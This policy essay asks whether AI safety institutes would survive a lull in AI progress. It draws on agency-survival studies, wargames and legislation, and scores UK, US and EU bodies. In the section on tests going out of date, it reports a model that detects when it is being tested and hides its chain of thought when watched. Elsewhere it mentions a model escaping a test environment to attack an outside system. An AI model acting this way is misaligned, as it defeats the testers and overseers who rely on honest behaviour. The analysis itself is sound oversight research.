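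A safety body would therefore have more to watch during a plateau. If use grew by 40% a year while an unfunded institute lost 20% of its capacity each year, then after five years use would be more than five times as high and the institute would have about a third of its original capacity. Delay could also make rules harder to impose. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the Collingridge dilemma, after the scholar who observed that a technology's risks are hard to foresee until it is in wide use, when it has become hard to regulate.

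The same spread would help defenders, who could use existing models to find and repair flaws in software. Testers would also have years to study models that had stopped changing, an opportunity they have never had. So neglect during a plateau is more harmful than it was for asteroids, but an institute that keeps its funding also has an easier job.

### Progress that outsiders cannot see

Health officials can count malaria cases, but nobody outside the AI companies can directly measure how far their best models have advanced. Outsiders mostly judge by the products that companies release. After GPT-5 appeared in August 2025, the computer scientist Cal Newport asked in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* whether today's AI was "basically as good as it’s going to be for a while". Bloomberg Government's opinion piece *OpenAI’s ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI* called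 the launch a warning sign for policymakers, among others. The forum post *The biggest fallout from GPT-5’s botched launch* complained that policymakers swing between concern and complacency with each disappointing release.

Amodei noticed the same swings in an essay quoted on the website of Lockwood, who writes about computing. Amodei said that every few months the public decides AI is "hitting a wall", while its abilities have risen smoothly. He sells AI, so he has an interest in saying this. OpenAI's perplexity figures only partly support his claim, because pretraining seems to have stalled for a time.

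Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, explains how progress could become harder to see. Companies can improve a model's answers by giving it more computing power when it runs (inference). If they spend that power on customers, everyone sees the better answers. But a company could also use it in training, by letting a model reason at length about many problems, training a new model to reach the same answers quickly, and repeating the process. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in a similar way, and within three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the world champion. Ord was unsure whether this would work for language models.

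If it did, companies could make their best models much more capable without anyone outside knowing. Policymakers and the public could not try these models, so they would see no reason for stronger rules. Ord predicted less regulation, followed by "a more abrupt shock to the world" when companies released them. He therefore wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their plans and what their models can do.

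Events in 2026 only partly fit this. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public, yet the White House responded within months because the company had announced what the model could do. Officials can evidently react to a model that few people have used if its developer tells them about it. But they still depend on companies to volunteer that information, as Japan's nuclear regulator depended on Chubu for earthquake data.

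Ord's other scenario supports the optimists. If companies use the extra computing power mainly to answer customers' requests, the first AI systems to match human workers may cost more than the workers do. Researchers could then study these systems and show them to world leaders before companies could afford to use them widely.

### Tests that go out of date

A catalogue of asteroids stays useful for decades, but a test of an AI model can go out of date with the next release. Rodriguez describes two checks that have begun to fail. In safety tests of OpenAI's model Astra, the model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour proved little. Testers also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before answering, but Astra wrote much less of it when they told the model that someone was reading.

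Rules that rely on technical measurements also become outdated. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training to identify the models that may be most dangerous. On Ord's rule of thumb, giving a model ten times more computing power when it runs improves it about as much as using five times more in training. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations and then run with 10,000 times the usual power would therefore perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶, more than 60 times the threshold. The law would count only the operations used in training, which are a tenth of the threshold.

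AI testing therefore probably decays faster than disease surveillance or reactor inspection, though nobody has measured the rate. It would decay more slowly in a true plateau, because testers would face much the same models every year. An institute would lose the most if officials cut its budget while companies were still making progress that outsiders had missed.

Some kinds of capacity should last longer. Ojanen and colleagues surveyed 29 European experts in mid-2024, who agreed that the durability of AI regulation would depend more on enforcement than on technical details. The panel was small and offered opinions, and only three of its 41 responses came from industry. But their view is plausible, since people who know how to design a new test remain useful after the old one fails.

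Making today's methods permanent also carries a risk. Some people in the industry propose requiring developers to convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Under commercial pressure, auditors might accept weak arguments, and companies would continue "dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". A government that used a lull to write such a system into law could create a lasting institution that does not protect anyone.

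### What an investment slump would change

Some people think AI is a financial bubble that disappointment with the technology could burst. *After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026), a Vanderbilt University report, warns of a crash that could resemble the dot-com collapse of the early 2000s or even the financial crisis of 2008, according to The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for the AI Bubble*. In an interview for Tech Policy Press' *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts* (2026), Ramzanali called such a crash an opportunity to reform the technology industry and urged lawmakers to prepare before it came. *Policymakers Have to Prepare Now for When the AI Bubble Bursts* (MacCarthy, 2025) had also called for early preparation. Birkland gave this role to specialists, who keep proposals ready for the next event.

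A slump would weaken the industry's lobbying. On the forum thread *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, one writer wanted to use the slump to secure controls on large models and international treaties. Someone replying on another copy of the thread expected many AI researchers to be looking for work, some of whom could move into safety. The AI winters suggest that this person is right. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* is less hopeful about controls and treaties, because many safety advocates took positions inside institutions assuming that AI would rapidly become more useful. If that assumption looked wrong, fewer people might listen to them.

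These are campaigners' guesses. Coffee's history of finance offers some support, because crashes have often produced strong laws. But those laws dealt with the harm people had just suffered. After an AI crash, voters would be angry about lost savings and jobs. Legislators might well tighten investment rules without adding any on the testing of dangerous models, or even relax safety rules to help the industry recover.

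A slump could also remove the companies that cooperate. Most institutes test models by agreement with developers, and a developer that ran short of money might cut its safety staff or sell itself to an owner that had signed nothing. The survivors would be the companies with the most money, whatever their attitude to testing. Meta, which refused to sign the EU's code of practice, has a large advertising business to fall back on. American nuclear regulators never faced this problem, because they had legal power over whoever owned a reactor. Investors may not all leave, however. Anton Leicht, who thinks much spending on AI is sound, expects in *Bubble Politics* that investors will withdraw mainly the shallow investments when political enthusiasm fades.

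### A short record and a biased one

AI institutes have existed for only three years, which is too short a time for a decline at the usual speed to show. Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network was still gaining analysts three years after SARS, so the British institute's healthy budget does not rule out a later decline.

The older cases have the opposite problem, because many drew attention when something went wrong. Suppose 100 safety programmes go through a ten-year lull and half let their capacity lapse. Suppose also that each programme's chance of a disaster in those years is 10% if it keeps up its capacity and 20% if it doesn't.

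| Programmes | Number | Disasters | No disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept up their capacity | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| Let their capacity lapse | 50 | 10 | 40 |

Inquiries would follow the 15 disasters, and ten would find neglect. Nobody would investigate the 45 quiet successes or the 40 programmes that lapsed without harm, although those 40 make up four-fifths of the neglected programmes.

This selection bias affects the evidence that neglect leads to disaster more than the evidence that attention and money fade. The evidence about disaster relies heavily on inquiries and on a malaria review that collected only resurgences, while the evidence about fading comes largely from sources that do not depend on how things turned out, such as flood insurance records and aid databases. People can therefore be fairly confident that concern about AI would fade in a long lull, but less confident that this would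 end in disaster.

A list of famous programmes may also bias the comparison the other way, by making institutions look more durable than they are. Agencies that governments closed quietly leave few records and rarely attract historians, while planetary defence is easy to study because it survived.

### Simulated governments

Researchers have also used games to study how governments might treat AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reflects on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Players formed four teams, which represented the American government, the Chinese government and two technology companies. Each turn stood for two years, in which a team could take two policy actions of its own invention and decide how to use its AI researchers. A facilitator then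 judged the results, often by rolling dice. As the game went on, AI advanced towards systems that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

In the game, governments usually reacted to problems that AI had already caused. Sometimes they took strong action on safety in the early turns but then shifted to other goals. Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought real governments might also become complacent after a firm start and return to the subject only after an alarming accident. American elections also disrupted policy in the game, especially when power passed from a Democrat to a Republican.

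The games also gave some support to a slowdown. Players who paused development before the most advanced systems arrived often achieved better outcomes. But when a team was about to deploy such a system, facilitators almost always offered it the option to wait for safety reasons, and no team chose to wait.

The games can suggest what might happen, but they are weak evidence of what will happen. Three facilitators designed the game, ran it and wrote the paper with a fourth researcher. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the paper relies on memory. It also does not count how often attention moved away. Many players were already interested in AI risk, and five games took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI is common. The rules also produced some of the results. Teams had only two policy actions a turn, which made attention scarce,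 and the designers intended companies to race ahead unless governments acted early.

The game did not simulate an AI plateau either, because its designers deliberately made progress faster than they expected it to be in reality. The closest event to a plateau was a Chinese blockade of Taiwan's chip exports, which slowed AI research but also increased instability and mistrust. Governments in the game lost interest in safety while AI was still advancing quickly. If real governments behave similarly, they could become complacent without a lull.

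### Who expects a window and who expects complacency

Amodei makes the most prominent case for a slowdown as time to build. He thinks pausing AI made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good answer for what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act independently or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their dangers was like investigating human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". Today's models can do these things, and Amodei believes "an extra year or two", if companies used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. On this argument, a lull is worth more now than it would have been three years ago.

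Most of the work he has in mind would happen inside companies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists more careful operations, better alignment with human values, research into how models work, and longer testing. But he also wants society to have more time for public debate. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a complete pause and outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators with access like an employee's. Anthropic has begun to admit such evaluators voluntarily. The proposed law would also limit how fast companies could advance, partly to stop AI from taking over its own development.

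In *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong*, Gabriela Ramos agrees that companies need more breathing space. But she points out that the race continued after hundreds of people called for a pause in 2023, and she does not trust an oversight body run by the industry. A slowdown under such a body could give companies time to prepare while public institutions gained little. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher who works at Anthropic, separates the ability to restrain AI development from the abilities to make it safe and to measure its risks, and treats all three as necessary. A slowdown uses the first ability, and only deliberate work during the slowdown would improve the other two.

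The people who fear complacency, including Leicht and Ord, are mostly thinking of a lull that nobody chose or that only appears to be happening. Amodei describes a slowdown that people choose out of fear, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The sharper disagreement is about how long a slowdown would have to last. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group, does not believe that people are a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by an international agreement to slow down for many years.

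A slowdown of a year or two is short enough for the alarm of 2026 to last throughout. A slowdown of many years would have to last longer than it took American households to lose interest in flood insurance and Congress to begin loosening the Dodd-Frank Act. Lifland's plan may be safer if governments can keep to it, but it depends much more on the institutions that past lulls have tended to weaken.

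In August 2026, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the think tank IFP suggested in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that the United States prepare for a slowdown before anyone has settled how long it should last. More than 1,300 employees of American AI companies had already asked the government to help develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. Fist and Khan are unsure whether a slowdown will prove necessary, so they want the country to take steps now that would have few downsides if the fears turned out to be exaggerated, but would let the government slow AI development later if it had to.

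## Design features that help a safety body outlast a loss of attention

The preparations that Fist and Khan propose would be of little use if the bodies responsible for them declined once the alarm of 2026 faded. Political scientists have studied for fifty years which public agencies last, and their findings suggest which features governments could build into an AI safety body while voters are still worried.

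### How long agencies last

Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) compared the agencies inside American executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973 and found that only 27 had closed, which seemed to confirm a common belief that government agencies almost never die. But this method missed every agency that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973. Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) pointed out this gap and followed 426 federal agencies founded between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them (59%) had ended, although the paper gives the share as 62%.

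Lewis then estimated what affected an agency's hazard rate, the chance that an agency still in existence will end in the coming year.

| Circumstance | Estimated effect on the yearly risk of closure |
|---|---|
| A law founded the agency, not an executive order or similar decision | About half |
| The president belongs to a different party from the founding president | About two-thirds higher |
| One party holds both the White House and Congress | About twice |
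| The country is at war | More than twice |
| The agency has its own line in the budget | No clear difference |

Suppose an agency founded by executive order has a 6% chance of closing each year, and an agency founded by law has a 3% chance. The first would have a 54% chance of lasting ten years, and the second a 74% chance.

In 2025 the American AI centre had three of these risk factors. It had no founding statute, the founding president's party had lost the White House, and Republicans controlled both the White House and Congress. On Lewis's estimates, its yearly risk was nearly seven times that of an agency founded by law, with a president from the founding president's party and a divided government. When Democrats take over Congress in January 2027, the figure should fall to about three and a half times.

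These are averages for agencies with very different jobs. Legislators may also be more willing to pass a law for an agency that already has wide support, in which case the support would explain some of the extra years. Lewis also did not count a change of name as an ending, so the American centre has survived in his sense, although it has lost its directors and most of its public reports.

In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) used the same data and found that an agency's risk of being closed peaked about five years after its founding. They argue that politicians wait before deciding whether to close an agency because they learn about it mainly from rare failures, and because closing it is expensive and hard to undo. The British and American AI institutes will both turn five in November 2028, the month of the next American presidential election.

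Greasley and Hanretty (2016), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, studied 723 British bodies that worked at arm's length from ministers between 1985 and 2008. A change of governing party made no difference to their survival. Heavily indebted governments closed more of them, whereas Carpenter and Lewis had found fewer closures in the United States when the deficit was high. Regulators lasted longer than other bodies. Greasley and Hanretty think this is because closing a regulator makes investors doubt that the government will keep its promises. Bodies with a more independent legal form also lasted longer.

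In 2010, a new British government reviewed its public bodies to reduce their number. O'Leary (2015) found that it was five times more likely to mark advisory bodies for abolition or merger than other types. The AI Security Institute gives advice, cannot regulate, and belongs to a government department, so it lacks the protections that helped British agencies last.

The closest historical match for bodies founded in a scare may be the New Deal agencies of the Depression. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, traced 63 that opened between 1933 and 1936. More than half lasted 12 years or less, but 16 still existed in 2007. Democratic presidents and Congresses, from the same party that founded the agencies, abolished 83% of those that ended. Some had finished their work, such as those that gave emergency relief to the unemployed.

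New Deal agencies that were independent of any larger organisation were more likely than others to close at first, but less likely after about five and a half years. Agencies run by a board followed the same pattern, with the change at about six and a half years. Boin and colleagues concluded that no combination of design choices guarantees survival. They found no significant benefit from a founding law, but only 25 of the 63 agencies clearly had one, so they could easily have missed a real effect.

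Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied federal domestic programmes, rather than agencies, in *After Enactment* (2010). They found that programmes founded between 1971 and 2003 were more likely to end when the balance of parties in Congress had shifted since their creation.

None of these studies shows that a body that lasts also does its job. *The Politics of Agency Death*, by James, Petrovsky and colleagues, found that British executive agencies that missed their targets between 1989 and 2012 were no more likely to close than those that met them. Replacement agencies performed no better than the ones that closed. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that received a lot of media attention. This fits Jones and Baumgartner's view that renewed attention can endanger an institution more than a lull does.

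### A legal basis and protected money

A body has a statutory basis when a legislature creates it and sets its duties by law. In *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) explains why this might protect an American agency. The president usually needs Congress's agreement to close it, and the views of the typical member of Congress change more slowly than those of successive presidents. The committee that wrote the law also has a reason to defend the agency. By contrast, the American AI safety institute lost its original basis in a day when President Trump rescinded President Biden's order on AI safety in 2025.

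Setting up a safety body by law makes it rigid, because a legislature may take years to correct a mistake. A law also cannot guarantee that anyone will use the powers it grants. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and let it draw its money from the Federal Reserve, so that it would not depend on Congress's annual budget. In February 2025 a new acting director told the bureau's staff to stop most of their work and asked the Federal Reserve for no further money. The law was still in force, but it relied on the bureau's head to request the funds.

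Governments can protect a safety body's funding by fixing its budget for several years or by funding it through fees. A multi-year budget means officials don't have to justify a quiet year as soon as it ends, and they can offer specialists longer contracts. Canada's ten-year pledge to women's and girls' health kept its aid steady in 2025, when other donors were making cuts. James and colleagues found that agencies that depended less on government budgets were somewhat protected from closure. But a multi-year budget gives the finance ministry less flexibility in an emergency, and the whole sum comes up for review at once when the term ends.

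Fees would be harder to introduce for AI than for nuclear power. Reactor owners pay the NRC because they cannot operate without its licence. AI developers submit their models for testing voluntarily in the United States and Britain, so a fee for each test would give them a reason to stop. A government would first have to make testing compulsory or tax the companies. A few large companies would then provide most of the money, and the testing body would be short of funds if one of them failed in an investment slump. Like the NRC's licence holders, those companies would have a reason to want a smaller body.

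### Useful work, countable targets and the right to publish

A safety body that does useful work every week gives its staff practice and other people a reason to defend it. Singapore's infectious disease centre treats tuberculosis and dengue patients between epidemics, and Taiwan sells its ageing masks to hospitals. An AI institute could test the models that other departments want to buy, help them investigate failures, and maintain software that researchers use. The American centre has taken a step towards this through its agreement with the government's main purchasing agency.

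Everyday work can also crowd out the original purpose. Departments would ask an AI institute for quick answers about ordinary products, and those requests would usually seem more urgent than research into a catastrophe that may never happen. Managers could reserve part of the budget for the most dangerous capabilities, but they would then have to defend that part separately when money was short, which the everyday work was meant to avoid.

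Congress's target of finding 90% of large asteroids worked partly because auditors could measure how far NASA had fallen short. An equivalent target for AI would measure something the institute could influence, such as the share of leading models it tested before release or the share of serious flaws that developers fixed within 90 days. If such a figure fell during a lull, outsiders would see the decline before a disaster exposed it.

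People tend to meet a target with as little work as they can. Testers could, for example, examine every model briefly instead of examining a few properly. A score can also stop being useful, as the NRC's did once every plant had reached the top category. Officials would therefore need to change the method from time to time, even though figures from before and after a change would not be comparable.

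A target also depends on someone being free to report on it, and both GPHIN and the American centre largely lost that freedom. A law could require an institute to publish its findings within a set period, let ministers withhold only details that would help an attacker, and make them give written reasons each time.

The current American arrangements are less open. According to Senator Budd's office, the June 2026 order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share classified assessments with developers and researchers. Withholding assessments may be sensible when they contain instructions for breaking into computer systems, but it prevents anyone outside the government from judging their quality and researchers from building on them.

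A fixed term for the head of a safety body would make it harder to punish unwelcome findings. A four-day directorship like Collin Burns's could not happen if the law allowed dismissal only for misconduct. Such protection is legally weak in the United States, where the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that Congress could not shield the single head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from dismissal by the president. It also protects bad directors. Independence may be dangerous at first, as it was for the New Deal agencies, perhaps because a young body with no minister above it has nobody in the cabinet to defend it.

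### Reserves, insurers and specialists

A reserve fund with a preset trigger lets a body spend as soon as something goes wrong, without waiting for a legislature. The choice of trigger matters as much as the amount. WHO's contingency fund let it spend early in the 2026 Ebola epidemic, whereas the World Bank's pandemic facility, whose triggers were strict, paid out late for COVID-19. For AI, the trigger could be a confirmed case of a model breaking out of a test environment and attacking an outside system, as happened to Hugging Face in July 2026.

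Legislators who choose a trigger for releasing a reserve have to guess what the next emergency will look like, and the British planners who prepared for influenza guessed wrong. Letting an independent panel release the money as well could reduce this risk. A reserve cannot supply people who already know the work, so it would help most if the institute had signed contracts in advance with outside testers and computing providers. Finance ministers looking for savings also tend to target money that nobody has used for ten years.

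Insurers have helped sustain nuclear inspections by charging lower premiums to plants with better grades from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. This incentive works without public attention, but it relies on conditions that the AI industry lacks. American reactor owners must carry insurance, they cover one another's losses, and they fear that one accident would turn the public against them all. AI companies compete much more directly, and inspectors on loan from one developer would see a rival's secrets.

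Congress could create part of the missing incentive by making developers pay for damage. A survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), describes two proposals, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking. Insurers would then have a reason to ask how carefully a company tests its models. With few past losses to go on, they would find the risk hard to price and might refuse to cover the worst cases. Inspection grades would probably stay private, as INPO's do.

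INPO also borrows inspectors from utilities and matches the utilities' pay. An AI institute could use both methods, and staff who returned to their companies would take the testing habits with them. But loans create a conflict of interest, because people may hesitate to criticise an employer they are going back to. Past employment can also cause political trouble, as it did for Burns, and higher pay may annoy other civil servants. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House bill on the American centre caps the number of "critical technical experts" it could hire. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed removing the cap but withdrew the amendment because he could not yet say what number would be right.

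International partners can preserve skills and information that one government neglects. WHO kept the rules that GPHIN's work during SARS had helped bring about, even as GPHIN declined. If the American centre cannot publish, the British institute may be able to report on the same models, provided its agreements with developers allow it. But partners can leave, as the United States left WHO. There is also little statistical evidence on whether foreign partners help an agency survive, because Lewis left multilateral agencies out of his data.

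### Laws in force and bills in Congress

The European Union has gone furthest in putting AI oversight into law. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order a developer to change a model or withdraw it from the market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act tells the Commission to entrust this work to the AI Office, so a commissioner who lost interest could not simply drop it.

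Britain has no comparable law. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models, but by the autumn of 2026 the government had not introduced a bill. The AI Security Institute can therefore test a model only if the developer agrees, and ministers could close the institute without a new law.

Obernolte's bill would give the American centre a basis in law. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026. According to Roll Call, it would authorise $20 million a year for the fiscal years 2027 to 2032. This would permit the spending, but Congress would still have to vote the funds each year. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

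The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte wrote with the Democrat Lori Trahan, is broader. Crowell & Moring report that it would require developers to report incidents, undergo independent audits and assess their models continually. The commerce secretary, a member of the president's cabinet, could suspend or restrict a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk". The Biden and Trump administrations treated the American AI institute differently, which suggests that secretaries from different administrations might also use this power differently.

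Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may proceed without her co-author, Obernolte, who has not accepted the changes. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict, and would add audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new ones with little human involvement.

State laws can keep AI regulation going when federal interest fades. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, will require incident reports within 72 hours and create an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. A federal law that replaced these rules would simplify compliance for companies, but oversight would then depend on a single agency, with no state regulators to continue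 the work if that agency were neglected.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public from AI. This would give companies a reason to want the agency set up quickly. But an agency can exist on paper with no skilled staff, so the condition would be stronger if it required the agency to have hired specialists and carried out tests.

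Prospects for all these bills are uncertain. The Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, fewer than the 60 they need to force a vote on most bills, and Trump can veto what passes. Divided government may still protect existing bodies, since Lewis found that closures were about half as common under it.

### How the British, American and European bodies compare

The scores below are the author's assessment of the situation in early December 2026. A score of 2 means the feature is largely in place, 1 means it is partly in place, and 0 means it is missing.

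| Feature | UK AI Security Institute | US centre | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory basis | 0: ministers created it | 0: the House bill is not yet law | 2: the AI Act assigns its main duties |
| Protected money | 2: £240 million over several years | 0: Congress votes $10 million a year | 1: seven-year EU budget plan, which ends in 2027 |
| Useful quiet-time work | 2: regular tests and the Inspect software | 2: over 40 evaluations by May 2026 | 2: continuous supervision of developers |
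| Target and public reports | 1: a trends report but no legal target | 0: no target, and most reports have stopped | 1: no numerical target, but a legal duty to review the office by August 2028 |
| Independent head and right to publish | 1: it publishes, but has no legal right to | 0: two directors left in 2026, and officials halted most reports | 0: it is part of the Commission |
| Reserve with a preset trigger | 0: ministers decided on the extra £120 million | 0: extra money needs officials' approval | 0: the AI Act provides none |
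| Peer review tied to insurance | 0: no such scheme | 0: no such scheme | 0: no such scheme |
| Staff exchange and pay | 1: over 100 technical staff, but no INPO-style exchange | 0: money for fewer than 30 specialists | 1: over 125 staff, but no INPO-style exchange |
| International partners | 1: a voluntary network and joint tests | 1: the same network | 2: one set of rules for 27 countries |
| Total out of 18 | 8 | 3 | 9 |

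The totals weight every feature equally, which is certainly wrong, and another reader could easily reverse the order of the British and European bodies. The American centre would remain last under most reasonable changes to the scoring. It scores best on its work and its partners, the features that depend most on people's willingness to keep cooperating.

British ministers have given their institute more money than the law required, while the EU's AI Office has legal duties that would remain if commissioners lost interest. Political support has been enough for the British institute so far, through one change of government and one calm year. The table gives more weight to law because a long lull would wear away political support, but the evidence for that choice is mixed. Studies found that a founding law helped American agencies but made little difference to New Deal ones.

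### The risks of durability

A durable safety body can come to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Japan's nuclear regulator had a secure place in government before Fukushima, but the industry steered it. Rules that stop ministers from interfering with a body may also stop them from reforming it. The danger is greater for AI because the companies have most of the specialists, models and computing power. Britain's new biosecurity laboratory will use credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it could become reluctant to offend them. Publishing results and funding some tests independently would make any such reluctance easier to notice.

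Another danger is that legislators write today's methods into law. They can largely avoid this by legislating the duty and leaving the method to specialists. An act could require an institute to test whether the most capable models could help someone make biological weapons, without specifying the test. The AI Act partly does this, because the Commission can change the computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations without a new law. Flexible rules are also easier to weaken quietly, so the people who change them should have to publish their reasons.

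A body may also survive without doing anything useful. Boin and colleagues warn that an agency no politician can credibly threaten to close may stop adapting to what the public needs. They prefer giving agencies room to change over trying to make them permanent. An inactive AI institute could do more harm than none, since companies could point to it as proof that someone was checking their models.

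Fixed review dates are one remedy, and they may threaten a body's survival less than one would expect. Eleven of the New Deal agencies had an official end date or a fixed budget when they opened. They lasted 21.6 years on average, against 29.8 for the rest, and the difference in the risk of closure was not statistically significant. Some evidently persuaded politicians to keep them. But a scheduled review may fall in the middle of a lull, when a finance minister is looking for savings and few people remember why the body exists. The process would be fairer if reviewers had to check the body's vacancies, overdue reports and unfixed flaws against a standard written before the lull began, and if the legislature had to say who would take over its work before closing it.
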